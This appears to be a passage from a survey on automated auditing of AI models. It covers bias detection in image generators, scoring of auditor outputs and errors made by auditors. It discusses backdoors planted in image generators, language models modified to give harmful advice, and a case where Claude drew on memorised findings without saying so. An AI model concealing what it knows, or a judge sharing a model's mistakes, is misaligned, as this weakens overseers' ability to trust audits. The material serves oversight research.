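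This measure can miss a strong bias if the counterfactuals leave out the generator's usual output. Suppose every generated philosopher looks Greek and the counterfactuals specify Chinese, Nigerian and Native American philosophers. All three sets of images may differ from the original set by about the same amount, so the deviation would be close to zero even though every philosopher in the original set looks Greek.

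Averaging over prompts can also hide a bias. For 11 occupations, Stable Diffusion 1.5 had an average CAS of 0.56 with the male counterfactuals and 0.44 with the female ones. Version 2.1 had averages of 0.52 and 0.48, which Chinchure and colleagues interpret as lower gender bias. But images of librarians leaned female and images of chefs leaned male, so opposite biases can cancel out in the average. A better summary would average the absolute difference for each occupation.

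### Searching for revealing prompts

OpenBias and TIBET need someone to supply the captions or prompts, while MineTheGap searches for prompts that produce unusually uniform images. In each round it scores 15 prompts, keeps the five most biased, and has Llama 3.1 8B write two variations of each. The ten variations and five new random prompts form the next round. With 15 images per prompt, 25 rounds require about 5,600 images.

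The score has to work for any subject, so it doesn't use classes. The language model writes 15 more detailed versions of the prompt, such as "a dog playing on a beach", to represent the range of reasonable images. CLIP then measures the similarity of every text to every image:

score = ½ (*T* + *I*) / *M*.

To get *T*, the program finds the similarity between each text and its best-matching image, then takes the fourth lowest of these 15 values. It calculates *I* the same way, but from each image to its best-matching text. *M* is the average similarity of all the pairs. A lower score means more bias.

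Suppose there are only three texts, which put the dog on grass, on a beach and indoors, and the program uses the lowest value instead of the fourth lowest. Matching pairs have a similarity of 0.32 and other pairs 0.23. If each image shows a different place, *T* and *I* are both 0.32, *M* is 0.26, and the score is 1.23. If all three show grass, the beach and indoor texts have no good match, so *T* falls to 0.23 and the score to 1.06. The program can also show the user what is missing by reporting which texts had no match.

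*I* helps detect tendencies that the language model didn't anticipate. Stable Diffusion 2.1 mostly drew nurses in black and white, and FLUX often gave them masks. Images like these may match none of the texts well.

When Cohen and colleagues used the unmatched texts as prompts, the generators produced the missing variety. So a generator that always puts the dog on grass can draw it elsewhere, but only if the prompt specifies the setting. Stable Diffusion 1.4, the oldest of the four generators tested, had the least biased scores, and FLUX had the most biased. D'Incà and colleagues also found stronger biases in Stable Diffusion XL than in versions 1.5 and 2, so newer generators in this period often produced less varied images.

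To validate the score, Cohen and colleagues ranked professions by bias and compared the ranking with the gender and racial majorities in US labour statistics. The rank correlation was 0.72 for MineTheGap and 0.64 for OpenBias. This lead depends on using CLIP as the embedding model. With two other embedding models, MineTheGap's correlation was 0.63 and 0.62, and the researchers chose CLIP because it did best on this test. The test also covers only gender and race, which a fixed list of biases would have included.

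MineTheGap also argues that OpenBias's questions often don't fit the images. For the caption "The person is holding a hotdog with onions on it", OpenBias asked about the person's gender and age, but the images showed no person. MineTheGap's unmatched texts were about the location and whether a child was holding the hot dog.

*Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) describes another prompt search, which uses a language model to keep the prompts readable. It looks for new prompts that reveal social biases, not for new kinds of bias.

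### Biases proposed from the images

*AutoDebias* (Cai, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) shows the proposer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a few images with their prompt before it suggests any biases. Gemini then lists suspicious attributes and suggests alternatives to each. The method is meant to detect *backdoors*, associations that an attacker deliberately trains into a generator. In one of the paper's 17 planted failures, a prompt containing both "president" and "writing" produces a bald man. Others add a mohawk, a cowboy hat or a Nike T-shirt.

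The program keeps an attribute if it appears at least three times and

share of images with the attribute − expected share > 0.6.

This rule works for a cowboy hat, which should be rare, but not for gender. If half of the people in the images should be women and all of them are men, the difference is 0.5, so the program discards the bias.

Cai and colleagues report that AutoDebias detected the planted biases with an accuracy of 91.6%, compared with 31.1% for OpenBias. The first figure is an average over five categories and the second over only two, because OpenBias has no result for hairstyles, facial features or accessories. This mismatch doesn't favour AutoDebias, whose average on the two shared categories is about 97%. Other parts of the comparison do:

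- People selected the test images so that they contained only the target bias, which removed ambiguous cases. The accuracy therefore gives little idea of how often AutoDebias would raise a false alarm on an untouched generator.
- AutoDebias examined several overlapping groups of the 30 images in each category and kept the group with the strongest bias. If three separate groups each had a 60% chance of revealing the bias, at least one of them would do so 94% of the time.
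- OpenBias looks for patterns across large collections of captions, and the attacks were designed to add details that the text doesn't suggest. No sensible language model would read "president writing" and ask about baldness.

The last point is also the best argument for AutoDebias. An auditor that proposes biases from text alone will miss unusual ones, whether an attacker planted them or they arose in training. The experiment is good evidence for letting the proposer see the images, but the 60-point gap is not a reliable estimate of how much this helps. A fairer test would give both systems the same unselected images from clean and poisoned generators and count false alarms as well as detections.

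### Agreement with human judgments

The user studies of these systems asked people different things, so the results don't rank the methods.

| Study | What people judged | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| D'Incà and colleagues | The most common class, and the strength of the bias | Same class in 67% of cases; average difference in strength 0.15 |
| Chinchure and colleagues | Whether a proposed axis could be a bias for a prompt | Precision 0.90, recall 0.54 |
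| Chinchure and colleagues | The strength of social biases in ten images | Rank correlation 0.51 |
| Cohen and colleagues | Which of two sets of images was less biased | Correlation 0.71 |

GPT-3 named only about half of the bias axes that people considered relevant (a recall of 0.54). Recall was 0.87 for common social biases, so most of the axes it missed were less common ones. Participants judged whether a bias was plausible for the prompt, not whether the generator had it. When Chinchure and colleagues tested the strength of biases, they went back to a predefined set of social biases because people disagree so much about the others.

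OpenBias's 67% is disappointing, since finding the most common class should be easier than rating how serious a bias is. Some image sets may have been too evenly split to have a clear majority. Cohen and colleagues' study gives the best evidence on open-set biases. Participants compared images from a mined prompt with images from a random one, and most of them considered the mined prompt less biased in only four of 40 comparisons. They may simply have picked the more varied set as less biased, which would match what the score measures but wouldn't show that they found the other set harmful.

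### The choice of reference distribution

A severity score always measures distance from a reference distribution, and the choice of reference can determine whether a generator counts as biased. Suppose 90% of a generator's images of some profession show women, while women make up 75% of the workforce and 85% of the people in the training images for that profession. The excess is 40 percentage points compared with an even split, 15 compared with the workforce and 5 compared with the training data.

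OpenBias measures bias against an even split across classes. That standard is reasonable for gender but less so for a dog's surroundings, because a language model could list "on the moon" as a class and the generator would be penalised for leaving it out.

*BiasIG* (2026) instead measures how far the generated images are from a real-world demographic distribution. Such distributions are available for many occupations, but not for details such as where dogs play. *Mitigate One, Skew Another?* (2025) estimates the real-world distribution for computer programmers from 48 Google Images results. A sample of that size has a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points, and search results reflect which pictures people publish rather than who works as a programmer. Even accurate statistics may be the wrong target, because real occupational distributions often reflect unequal access to education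 and discrimination at work (Sakurai and Sato, 2025, *FairT2I*).

Comparing a generator's output with its training data can show whether the generator exaggerates what it learned. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) uses the term "amplification bias" for a shift away from the proportions in the training data. D'Incà and colleagues tested StyleGAN3, a face generator, for this bias and found that race and nose piercings were more skewed in its output than in its training photographs.

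MineTheGap uses a language model to describe the range of images that a prompt allows. This is the most practical choice for finding biases that nobody listed, because it needs no statistics and adapts to each prompt. But the language model may itself be biased, as Cohen and colleagues warn. For example, if it never describes a dog in snow, the generator isn't penalised for never drawing one.

An audit can avoid part of the problem by reporting the share of images that show each attribute along with the severity score. The score depends on the distribution the auditor chose as the reference, but readers can compare a count such as "grass in 15 of 15 images" with whatever distribution they consider right.

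### Correcting the generator

FairT2I changes the prompt and leaves the generator alone. A language model lists attributes that the prompt leaves open, the program picks a value for each at random, and it adds the value to the prompt, as in "a portrait photo of a computer programmer, gender: non-binary". Each image gets a new draw. The user sets the target distribution through a temperature *T*:

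probability of a value ∝ (real-world share)^(1/*T*).

For a profession that is 90% men and 10% women, *T* = 1 reproduces those shares, *T* = 2 gives 75% and 25%, and a very high *T* approaches an even split. Sakurai and Sato report that, in user studies, the method made images more diverse. It requires no training, so an operator can change the target at any time. But it corrects only what the language model can guess from the prompt, so it would be unlikely to remove an unexpected detail such as a mohawk, and it works only if the generator follows the added words.

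AutoDebias retrains the generator using the alternatives that Gemini suggested for each bias. If the generator always shows doctors wearing bandanas, for example, the alternatives include a surgical cap. On every third training step, the generator produces images from the affected prompts, and a version of CLIP scores them for the bias and for the alternatives. The training lowers the bias score and raises the others. The remaining steps use ordinary captioned images to preserve quality.

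The planted attributes originally appeared in almost 90% of images. After the correction, the average fell to between 12% and 20%, depending on which of three vision-language models counted them. The fedora still appeared in at least 40% of images according to all three models, though Cai and colleagues call the remaining rates negligible.

A low rate can also mean that the correction went too far. The planted gender fell from 85.2% of images to 8.5%, by one model's count. If the remaining images show the other gender, the generator is now more skewed than before, but in the opposite direction, and OpenBias's severity score would rise from 0.40 to 0.58. The rate of the planted attribute is a good measure for a cowboy hat, which should almost disappear, but a correction for gender should be measured against a target share.

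Correcting one attribute may also shift another. Using TIBET, Chinchure and colleagues found that adding a region to the prompt "pharmacist" raised the proportion of men for Asia and Africa and lowered it for Europe. A developer who adds regions to prompts to make the images more diverse should therefore measure gender again.

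## Scoring the descriptions an audit produces

The user studies of image generators could not rank the methods because each study asked people a different question. Scores for auditors in general have the same problem, because some compare the auditor's descriptions with a known correct answer, others use only the subject model's behaviour on new inputs, and a few depend on someone's opinion.

### Matching a known answer

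When researchers have planted a failure, they can check whether the auditor described it, usually with an LLM judge. For the artificial problems in SynD5, Zhong and colleagues gave Claude v1.3 six labelled examples and had it rate each answer as "equivalent", "similar" or "irrelevant" to the correct one. Only "equivalent" answers counted as correct. Their conclusions did not change when they also accepted "similar" answers or when they used a different judge.

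If there are several known failures, the auditor needs two scores. *Precision* is the share of its descriptions that match a known failure, and *recall* is the share of known failures that at least one description matches. Describing a real failure that nobody planted lowers precision, while repeated descriptions of the same known failure all count as matches. In the comparison with GH-ESD, about 1,300 of HiBug2's tag combinations counted towards its precision, but they covered only about 15 known slices, or nearly 90 per slice. Recall can't be calculated for all of a real model's failures, because nobody knows how many there are.

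The judge may also miss the difference between a correct description and one that is too broad. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of 2,275 small functions with known descriptions. An auditor can run each function on any inputs and has to work out what the function does. Most transform numbers or strings, but 275 imitate parts of a language model. Some of these give a high score to words related to a concept, such as road transport. Others return a fact about the input, such as a country's capital, and many have an exception, such as returning "undefined" for South American countries.

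When GPT-4 compared descriptions directly, it treated "transportation" and "road transportation" as the same function. It also rated "maps countries to capitals" as highly similar to a version with an exception for South American countries, even though that exception would be the failure in a failure audit.

### Testing a description on examples

Schwettmann and colleagues therefore scored most descriptions with "unit tests". An evaluator receives the auditor's description and three examples, one from the function being described and two from other functions of the same type. It must pick the example that fits the description. For the capitals function, the choices might be Germany → Berlin, Germany → Europe and ruby → red. Each function has ten tests.

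The evaluator was Vicuna-13B, a small language model fine-tuned for this task. Given the correct descriptions, it picked the right example at least 95% of the time, but it had been trained on correct descriptions of the same functions. Better evidence comes from comparing it with human judges who took the same tests. On GPT-4's descriptions of the imitation language-model parts, the evaluator's scores for individual functions had a rank correlation of about 0.9 with the judges' scores.

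The tests can still be lenient despite that agreement. An agent running on GPT-4 scored 82% on string functions in the unit tests, but the code it wrote for them reproduced the outputs exactly only 23% of the time. Some of the gap may come from coding mistakes, though Schwettmann and colleagues attribute it mainly to the leniency of the tests. With three choices, guessing is right a third of the time, so an evaluator that knew the answer in 73% of tests and guessed in the rest would score 82%.

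The scoring is lenient partly because the wrong examples are chosen at random. FIND has 140 single concepts, and about six of them concern transport other than by road, such as aircraft and sailing. If the wrong examples come from two random concepts, a test for road transport will include one of those six only about 8% of the time. In most tests, the description "transportation" therefore scores as well as "road transportation".

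The score also does little to penalize a description for missing an exception. The agent almost never found exceptions, yet its average score was slightly higher on functions that had one than on those that didn't. Only two of the ten tests cover the exception, and a description that omits it can pass even those. For example, if the other choices are about gemstones and rivers, a description that mentions only countries is enough to pick out Peru → "undefined".

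Closer alternatives would make the tests stricter. To test "misses closed umbrellas", an evaluator could look at three photographs of umbrellas and choose the one the detector missed. This needs no known description, so it would also work on a real detector. SAIA's predictiveness score, which checks predictions about newly generated images, needs no known description either.

Schwettmann and colleagues report that the best agent in FIND failed on 48% of functions overall. But its average success rate over the four types of function is also about 48% if strings are scored by code, so the reported figure may be the share it got right. Either way, it described about half of the functions adequately.

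### Published explanations as the answer key

Researchers can also check whether an auditor reproduces what human experts have already found. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tried this with six published analyses of *circuits*, the groups of components inside a language model that carry out a particular task. Most of the components are *attention heads*, which move information from earlier words to later ones. In the best-known analysis, GPT-2 Small completes a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. Researchers had sorted the 18 heads involved into six groups, including the "name movers", which copy the right name to the end of the sentence.

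For each component, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 proposed several hypotheses, ran experiments and revised them, making 14 tool calls on average. It could, for example, look at which words a head attended to or replace the head's output with its output on a different sentence. In the one-shot version, Claude received a fixed set of experimental results and wrote its explanation in a single pass. GPT-5 then matched each explanation to one of the published descriptions. The agent did about as well as the one-shot version, and both came fairly close to the experts.

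The judge's task was easier for some circuits than for others. One circuit, which predicts an end year for a war that is later than its start year, has only two published groups, one made up entirely of attention heads and the other entirely of MLP layers. A system could separate them perfectly by component type without running an experiment, and a judge that guessed would match half of the explanations correctly.

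Some published answers are also questionable. Earlier researchers labelled one head in Pythia-160M, a small language model, a "previous-token" head, meaning that it should attend to the token just before the current one. Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 passages of general text, and the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. The head may be more consistent on the sentences in the original study, but then the label should include that condition.

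They found a larger discrepancy in a circuit that tracks which object is in which box. The original study describes 40 of the circuit's heads as fetching the object from the box being asked about. On 500 examples, 28 of the 40 attended most strongly to the correct object less than half the time. An auditor that described these heads accurately could score lower for disagreeing with the published label.

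Another problem is that the model may have memorised the published findings. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the Mary-and-John circuit without giving it experimental results, it listed the exact positions and published roles of at least 16 of the 18 heads. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit. Claude hadn't mentioned recognising the task during the analysis, and most of its explanations avoided the published terms, so the memorisation would have been easy to miss. Haklay and colleagues confirmed memorisation only for this circuit. For the task with objects in boxes, Claude said it didn't know the published findings, but it still guessed a procedure much like the published one.

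To find out how much Claude relied on memory, they mixed the results of its experiments with shuffled copies:

noisy result = (1 − *α*) × real result + *α* × shuffled result.

On the Mary-and-John circuit, accuracy changed little until *α* passed 0.7 and then fell sharply for both systems. Claude still had the task and the head's position when the results were pure noise, so memory alone can't explain their success. At lower noise levels, accuracy may have held steady because Claude remembered the answer, or because it found the real pattern by comparing sentences. Shuffling would probably put the false patterns in a different place each time.

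### Swapping components

Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that needs no published explanation. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. They first swap the weights that determine where the two heads attend and then, separately, the weights that determine what the heads write. After each swap, they measure the Jensen-Shannon distance between the model's original and new next-token probabilities. They average the two measurements to get the distance between the heads.

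A good grouping puts heads close to others in their own group and far from the rest. For each head, the *silhouette score* is

(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*),

where *a* is its average distance to the other heads in its group and *b* is its average distance to the nearest other group. If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.3, the score is 0.33. The score can range from −1 to 1, and the table gives the average over all heads in a circuit.

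| Circuit | Random grouping | Published grouping | Agent: average (best) | One-shot: average (best) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mary and John, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 (0.12) | −0.08 (0.21) |
| Mary and John, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 (0.15) | 0.00 (0.09) |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 (0.30) | 0.00 (0.30) |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 (0.05) | 0.02 (0.06) |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 (−0.09) | −0.09 (−0.08) |

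The date circuit is missing, presumably because the test covers only attention heads and all of that circuit's heads belong to one group. In four of the five circuits, groupings with higher scores tended to agree more with the published grouping. In the fifth, the Pythia circuit, the correlation was close to zero.

The swap test is a useful check on whether two components belong together, but the explanation of what they do has to be tested separately. The published grouping for objects in boxes has one of the higher scores in the table, even though its main label doesn't fit most of the heads it covers. Heads that barely affect the output will also look interchangeable, whatever they do.

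### Frequency and accuracy

Most audits have no access to the subject model's weights and must work from its outputs. For comparisons between two language models, *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* defines two measures on new pairs of responses:

- *Frequency* is the share of pairs in which the judge finds that the description applies to one response more than the other.
- *Accuracy* is the share of those pairs in which the description names the right model.

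Some earlier work combined the two by subtracting the share of pairs in which the description is wrong from the share in which it is right. With frequency *f* and accuracy *a*, the description is right in *fa* of all pairs and wrong in *f*(1 − *a*), so

net difference = *f*(2*a* − 1).

Net difference doesn't distinguish a description that rarely applies but is reliable from one that always applies but is barely better than chance, which is the distinction an auditor most needs. The description of harmful advice in the modified Qwen model applied to 3.4% of pairs and was always right, so its net difference is 0.034. A description that applied to every pair and was right 51.7% of the time would have the same score. On 500 test pairs, the first was right 17 times out of 17, which guessing would achieve about once in 131,000 tries. The second would be right about 259 times, and guessing would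 do at least that well about one time in four.

The table shows the net difference for five descriptions of this model, along with two ratings explained below.

| The modified model… | Frequency | Accuracy | Net difference | Interest (1–5) | Abstraction (1–5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gives much shorter responses | 82.6% | 94.2% | 0.730 | 1.67 | 4.00 |
| invents facts | 39.1% | 71.3% | 0.167 | 3.33 | 5.00 |
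| presents harmful advice as a simple solution | 17.2% | 96.5% | 0.160 | 4.33 | 5.00 |
| uses more connecting words in sentences that encourage harm | 9.0% | 91.1% | 0.074 | 4.33 | 3.33 |
| gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 3.4% | 100% | 0.034 | 2.67 | 5.00 |

Sorting by net difference puts the shorter responses first and the plainest statement of the danger last.

Frequency also depends on the judge's instructions, which require the judge to apply four tie-breakers before deciding that a description doesn't apply. This encourages the judge to choose a response even when the difference is slight, which probably raises the frequency of vague descriptions and lowers their accuracy. Frequency seems more reliable for concrete behaviours. In the Gemini comparison, for example, the judge's figure for the use of tables was close to the direct count.

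Neither measure penalises an auditor for what it misses. The descriptions of the modified Gemma model scored well on accuracy even though none mentioned the planted assumption about the user's gender. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* also reports an *acceptance rate*, the share of proposed descriptions that the judge accepts on the data used to write them. A low rate suggests that the proposer is unreliable, but a high rate doesn't show that its descriptions hold for new data.

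### Ratings of interest and usefulness

An accurate description can still be useless, so the researchers had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4 each score how interesting every description was from 1 to 5, then averaged the three scores. They told the models to assume that the description was true and to consider its impact, novelty, specificity, breadth and practical consequences. Abstraction has a separate scale, from 1 for a particular word or symbol to 5 for a general pattern of behaviour. A higher abstraction score isn't necessarily better, because a description such as "gives better responses" is very abstract but hard to act on.

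The ratings are sensitive to wording. The plain statement that the model gives dangerous advice got 2.67 for interest, while the odd claim about connecting words got 4.33, although the raters were instructed not to reward writing style. For abstraction, they were supposed to score a claim about word choice at the level of the words, normally a 1 or 2, but they gave the claim about connecting words 3.33. Averaging the ratings of three models reduces the effect of one model's quirks but not of biases they share. The researchers consider the absolute scores hard to interpret but the rankings informative. However, the ranking of these two descriptions is hard to defend.

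Ratings of importance would be subjective even with better raters, because importance depends on the reader. A change in the use of tables matters to a company whose software processes the responses, but hardly matters to a safety team. Zhong and colleagues partly address this by asking whether a description is relevant to a stated goal. Their three raters agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.56, but each separately found that giving the proposer a goal made its descriptions more relevant. Subjective ratings can therefore be used to compare two auditors fairly well, even when people disagree about individual descriptions.

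### Measuring novelty

Novelty depends on what the reader already knows, so nobody can judge it from the description alone. A description saying that Qwen gives harmful advice won't surprise someone who knows it was trained on risky financial advice, but it could alarm someone who doesn't. An LLM rater that receives only the description isn't told which reader to assume.

Zhong and colleagues asked raters how hard it would be to think of a description in five minutes. This is clearer than asking "Is it novel?", but the raters had just read the description, which may have made it seem more obvious than it was.

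A more objective approach is to have a language model guess likely failures from a description of the task. The auditor gets credit for novelty only if a confirmed failure is missing from the guesses. By this standard, 12 of the 14 failures that MultiMon found in CLIP were novel. The same check would have shown that Claude could guess much of the circuit for objects in boxes. Memorisation does less harm here than in the other tests, since a failure that a language model remembers from a published paper isn't new.

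The result depends on the number of guesses, because a longer list leaves fewer failures that count as novel. It also depends on the judge that compares the guesses with the findings. If the judge treats "transportation" and "road transportation" as the same, a broad guess can stop a specific discovery from counting as novel. Developers could supplement this check by writing down, before the audit starts, which failures they expect. Their list would be a better record of what they knew than their opinions afterwards.

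### Allowing several guesses

An auditor that can submit several answers has an advantage over one that can submit only one. VisDiff scored much higher on VisDiffBench when any of its top five descriptions could earn credit. AuditBench, a benchmark of language models with planted behaviours, allows ten guesses. Allowing several guesses is reasonable if a person will check them all, but it also rewards auditors for knowing what benchmarks usually contain. If the planted behaviours came from 20 familiar types, an auditor that named ten of them at random would be right half the time without querying the subject model.

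The judge's mistakes also add up over many guesses, as in the persona experiment. If the judge accepts 5% of incorrect guesses, an auditor that makes ten incorrect guesses has a 40% chance of getting credit for at least one. A fair comparison gives every auditor the same number of guesses and includes a baseline that guesses without access to the subject model.

Reporting the best of several runs has a similar effect. Haklay and colleagues produced 15 groupings for each circuit. For acronyms, the agent's silhouette scores averaged −0.02 with a spread of 0.17, but its best score was 0.30, almost twice that of the published grouping. If the scores were normally distributed with that average and spread, the highest of 15 would be about 0.27. The best score is therefore a poor predictor of a single run's score.

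### Cost per confirmed finding

An audit's cost per confirmed finding includes the cost of checking wrong guesses. For D5, Zhong and colleagues spent about $115 on human ratings per confirmed finding. That excludes the cost of running the system and the researchers' time choosing which findings to test.

The auditor for side effects of model changes looks far less expensive. A full comparison cost $18, which comes to about 12 cents per passing description for the distilled model and $1.70 for the unlearned model. But a language model confirmed those descriptions, while people confirmed the D5 findings. The difference between the two models also shows that the cost per description depends on how much there is to find, so auditors need to be compared on the same subject model.

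Repeated findings make an audit look more efficient than it is. If an auditor describes one failure in ten ways, the cost per description is only a tenth of the cost per failure found. Comparing the examples that each description selects can help correct the count. Two descriptions that select nearly the same examples should usually count as one finding.

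## Errors made by the auditor itself

Every component of an auditor is a model with its own weaknesses. A component's mistakes can hide a real failure or make the auditor describe one that doesn't exist. Mistakes the auditor shares with the subject model are the hardest to notice, because the components then agree.

### What the captioner leaves out

If the captions never mention whether an umbrella is open, a proposer that reads only captions can't suggest that a detector misses closed umbrellas. A larger captioner may make different mistakes rather than fewer. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used GPT-4o to sort the failures of two vision-language models on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The compact model, SmolVLM2-500M, more often left out key objects, which can hide a failure from an auditor. The larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B mostly misdescribed the scene, which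 can lead an auditor to suggest a failure that doesn't exist. The comparison is rough because it covers 100 failures per model and GPT-4o judged them from text alone.

If the captions of the errors look just like those of the successes, they may be leaving out what the errors share. The errors may also have nothing in common, so someone needs to look at about 20 of the images, write down what stands out and check whether the captions include it. If they don't, the auditor can ask a vision-language model about that detail directly, such as whether each umbrella is open, or give the proposer the images instead of the captions.

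### What the proposer expects

A proposer will usually find a pattern in a handful of examples, even when no real pattern exists. Suppose images have 100 independent attributes, each present in half of the images and none related to the errors. In a prompt with five errors and five successes, an average of three or four attributes will appear in at least four of the errors and at most one of the successes. With 20 errors and 20 successes, only about 0.3% of prompts would contain an attribute that appears in at least 16 of the errors and at most four of the successes.

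Held-out data can expose these false patterns but can't add hypotheses the proposer never wrote. Language models tend to suggest familiar biases. SAIA's benchmark tests for this with 30 detectors that depend on age or gender in a stereotypical way, such as a tie detector that responds more strongly to men, and 30 that reverse these associations. According to *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, SAIA's descriptions were less predictive for the reversed detectors, though they still improved over successive rounds.

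SAIA's developers suspect that its language model's expectations may narrow the hypotheses SAIA considers and make it favour confirming evidence. The image generator may also contribute to the errors. When a prompt asked for "a person wearing a tie", the generator almost always produced a man, so SAIA would rarely come across a woman wearing one by accident.

An auditor can detect a proposer's expectations by running it without any examples. If it writes much the same list as it did with them, the examples had little influence. Using several proposers also helps. When Tong and colleagues gave the same sentence pairs to three language models, GPT-4 named 14 failures of CLIP, Claude named 11 and GPT-3.5 named 8. Each of the two collections of pairs also revealed a failure that the other missed, confusion about time in one case and about numbers in the other.

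A varied list of hypotheses from one proposer is only weak evidence that it isn't relying on familiar biases. SAIA's hypotheses about a single detector were varied, with an average CLIP similarity of 0.073, compared with 0.094 between the correct descriptions of all 130 benchmark models. SAIA still did worse on the reversed detectors, whose biases run opposite to the familiar ones. A more direct remedy is to test each familiar bias in both directions, for example by generating as many images of women in ties as of men in ties.

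### What the verifier can't tell apart

A verifier based on CLIP shares CLIP's insensitivity to negation and quantifiers, which MultiMon exposed. If CLIP's text encoder places "a street with no people" close to "a street with people", both descriptions will select many of the same images. A detector that fails on empty streets could then have almost the same error rate on both sets of images.

The auditor can check for this by ranking the images by a description and again by its opposite. If the rankings are similar, the verifier is not responding to the word that differs between the two descriptions. LADDER avoids negation because its test sentences name what the images lack, such as water. For "few" and "many", an object detector that counts is a better verifier than CLIP.

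The prompt may influence a vision-language model's answer to a question about an image. *VLTest* (2026) generates variants of existing test questions to find failures that arise from the combination of an image and a text. Its judge receives the original answer as a reference and checks whether it is still correct for the variant. Seeing this answer may bias the judge towards accepting it, and human annotators found cases where the judge missed that the correct answer had changed. It would be safer for the judge to answer the new question before receiving the reference.

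The results of an audit also depend on which model is used as the verifier. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, an average of 29.3 descriptions of the knowledge-edited model passed per prompt bank with Qwen as the verifier, compared with 14.0 with Gemini and 16.7 with GPT-5 nano. As with the unlearned model, the lower counts probably reflect missed differences. A verifier whose input revealed which model wrote each response could instead produce a higher count by accepting false descriptions.

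### What the image generator adds

An auditor that creates its own test images relies on the image generator to follow the prompt. If the generator randomly fails to follow prompts, unrelated pictures end up in both comparison groups and shrink the measured difference. If it adds details that weren't in the prompt, it can create a difference. For example, if the generator puts a child in most of its classroom images, a teddy bear detector that depends on children will appear to depend on classrooms.

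SAIA's developers tested it on both kinds of error. In one experiment, they replaced the prompt with an empty string in half of the calls to the image generator, which then drew something unrelated. SAIA noticed the problem in 80% of the corrupted trials and either changed its approach or ignored the bad images. The 20% it missed are worrying, because a subtler error, such as a blue bus in place of a red one, would be harder to catch than an unrelated picture.

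In the other experiment, the subject model was a tie detector that depends on the presence of a man. The researchers changed "a person" in SAIA's prompts to "a man" in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of cases, and to "a woman" in the rest. SAIA found the correct dependency at all five settings, but it needed more iterations when the generator produced mostly men, probably because the images lacked contrast. If every picture shows a man, the detector gives them all high scores whatever else SAIA changes.

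This result is encouraging, but it covers only one detector, and SAIA's instructions already suggest looking for demographic biases. SAIA could also avoid the injected bias by specifying a woman in its prompts, since the researchers changed only prompts that said "a person".

An auditor can catch image-generation errors by having a separate model check each image against its prompt and list anything the prompt didn't request. If children appear in 80% of the classroom images and 10% of the others, the comparison can't separate the effect of the classroom from the effect of the children. When SAIA detected that the generator had ignored a prompt, it usually edited a real photograph instead, which keeps the rest of the scene the same.

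### When the components share a mistake

Each mistake described so far comes from one component, so a different component might catch it. That protection fails if the same images confuse both the verifier and the subject model. Suppose a classifier gets 100 of 1,000 bird photographs wrong, and a proposer suggests that it fails on birds facing away from the camera. If 200 of the birds face away and the classifier gets 20 of those wrong, its error rate is 10% whether or not the bird faces away, so the description is false.

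The verifier recognises all 200 birds that face away, but it also wrongly includes 40 others. If those 40 are a random selection, the classifier will be wrong on about four of them and no gap will appear. But if blurred photographs cause errors in both models, and the verifier defaults to "yes" on unclear images, the classifier could be wrong on all 40. The table also shows the opposite problem, in which the verifier's errors hide a real failure. In that case, the classifier gets 80 of the 200 birds facing away wrong, and the verifier misses 70 of those 80.

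| Case | Verifier says "facing away": errors/images | Remaining images: errors/images | Measured gap | True gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False description, random mistakes | 24/240 (10.0%) | 76/760 (10.0%) | 0 points | 0 points |
| False description, shared mistakes | 60/240 (25.0%) | 40/760 (5.3%) | 19.7 points | 0 points |
| Real failure, shared mistakes | 10/130 (7.7%) | 150/870 (17.2%) | −9.5 points | 30 points |

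The false gap of 19.7 points is almost nine standard errors from zero, so it would pass any of the statistical tests described earlier. More photographs would only make it look more certain. The verifier's overall accuracy of 96% doesn't reveal the problem either. The problem appears only when someone checks the verifier separately on the classifier's successes, where it is always right, and on the classifier's errors, where it is right 60% of the time. Someone who read 30 of the 60 errors in the false slice would find about 20 birds that don't face away.

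### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two language models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. For the 71 models on Helm, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, whose questions usually have ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

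On the Hugging Face leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, sharing a developer raised the rate at which they gave the same answer by about seven percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by about eight. Those effects are small compared with the overall excess agreement, so choosing a verifier from another company removes only part of the problem. The company's name can also be a poor guide. One model from Google and one from Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

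A judge that shares a model's mistake will mark the wrong answer as correct. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, the grades overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company. They underestimated the accuracy of stronger models, because the judge marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had missed.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar bias in judges that graded free-form answers without an answer key. They measured the similarity of two models with

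CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. For example, two models that are each right on 70% of four-option questions should agree on 0.7² + 0.3²/3 = 52% of them. If they agree on 76%, their CAPA is 0.24/0.48 = 0.5. The full version uses the probabilities that the models give to each option.

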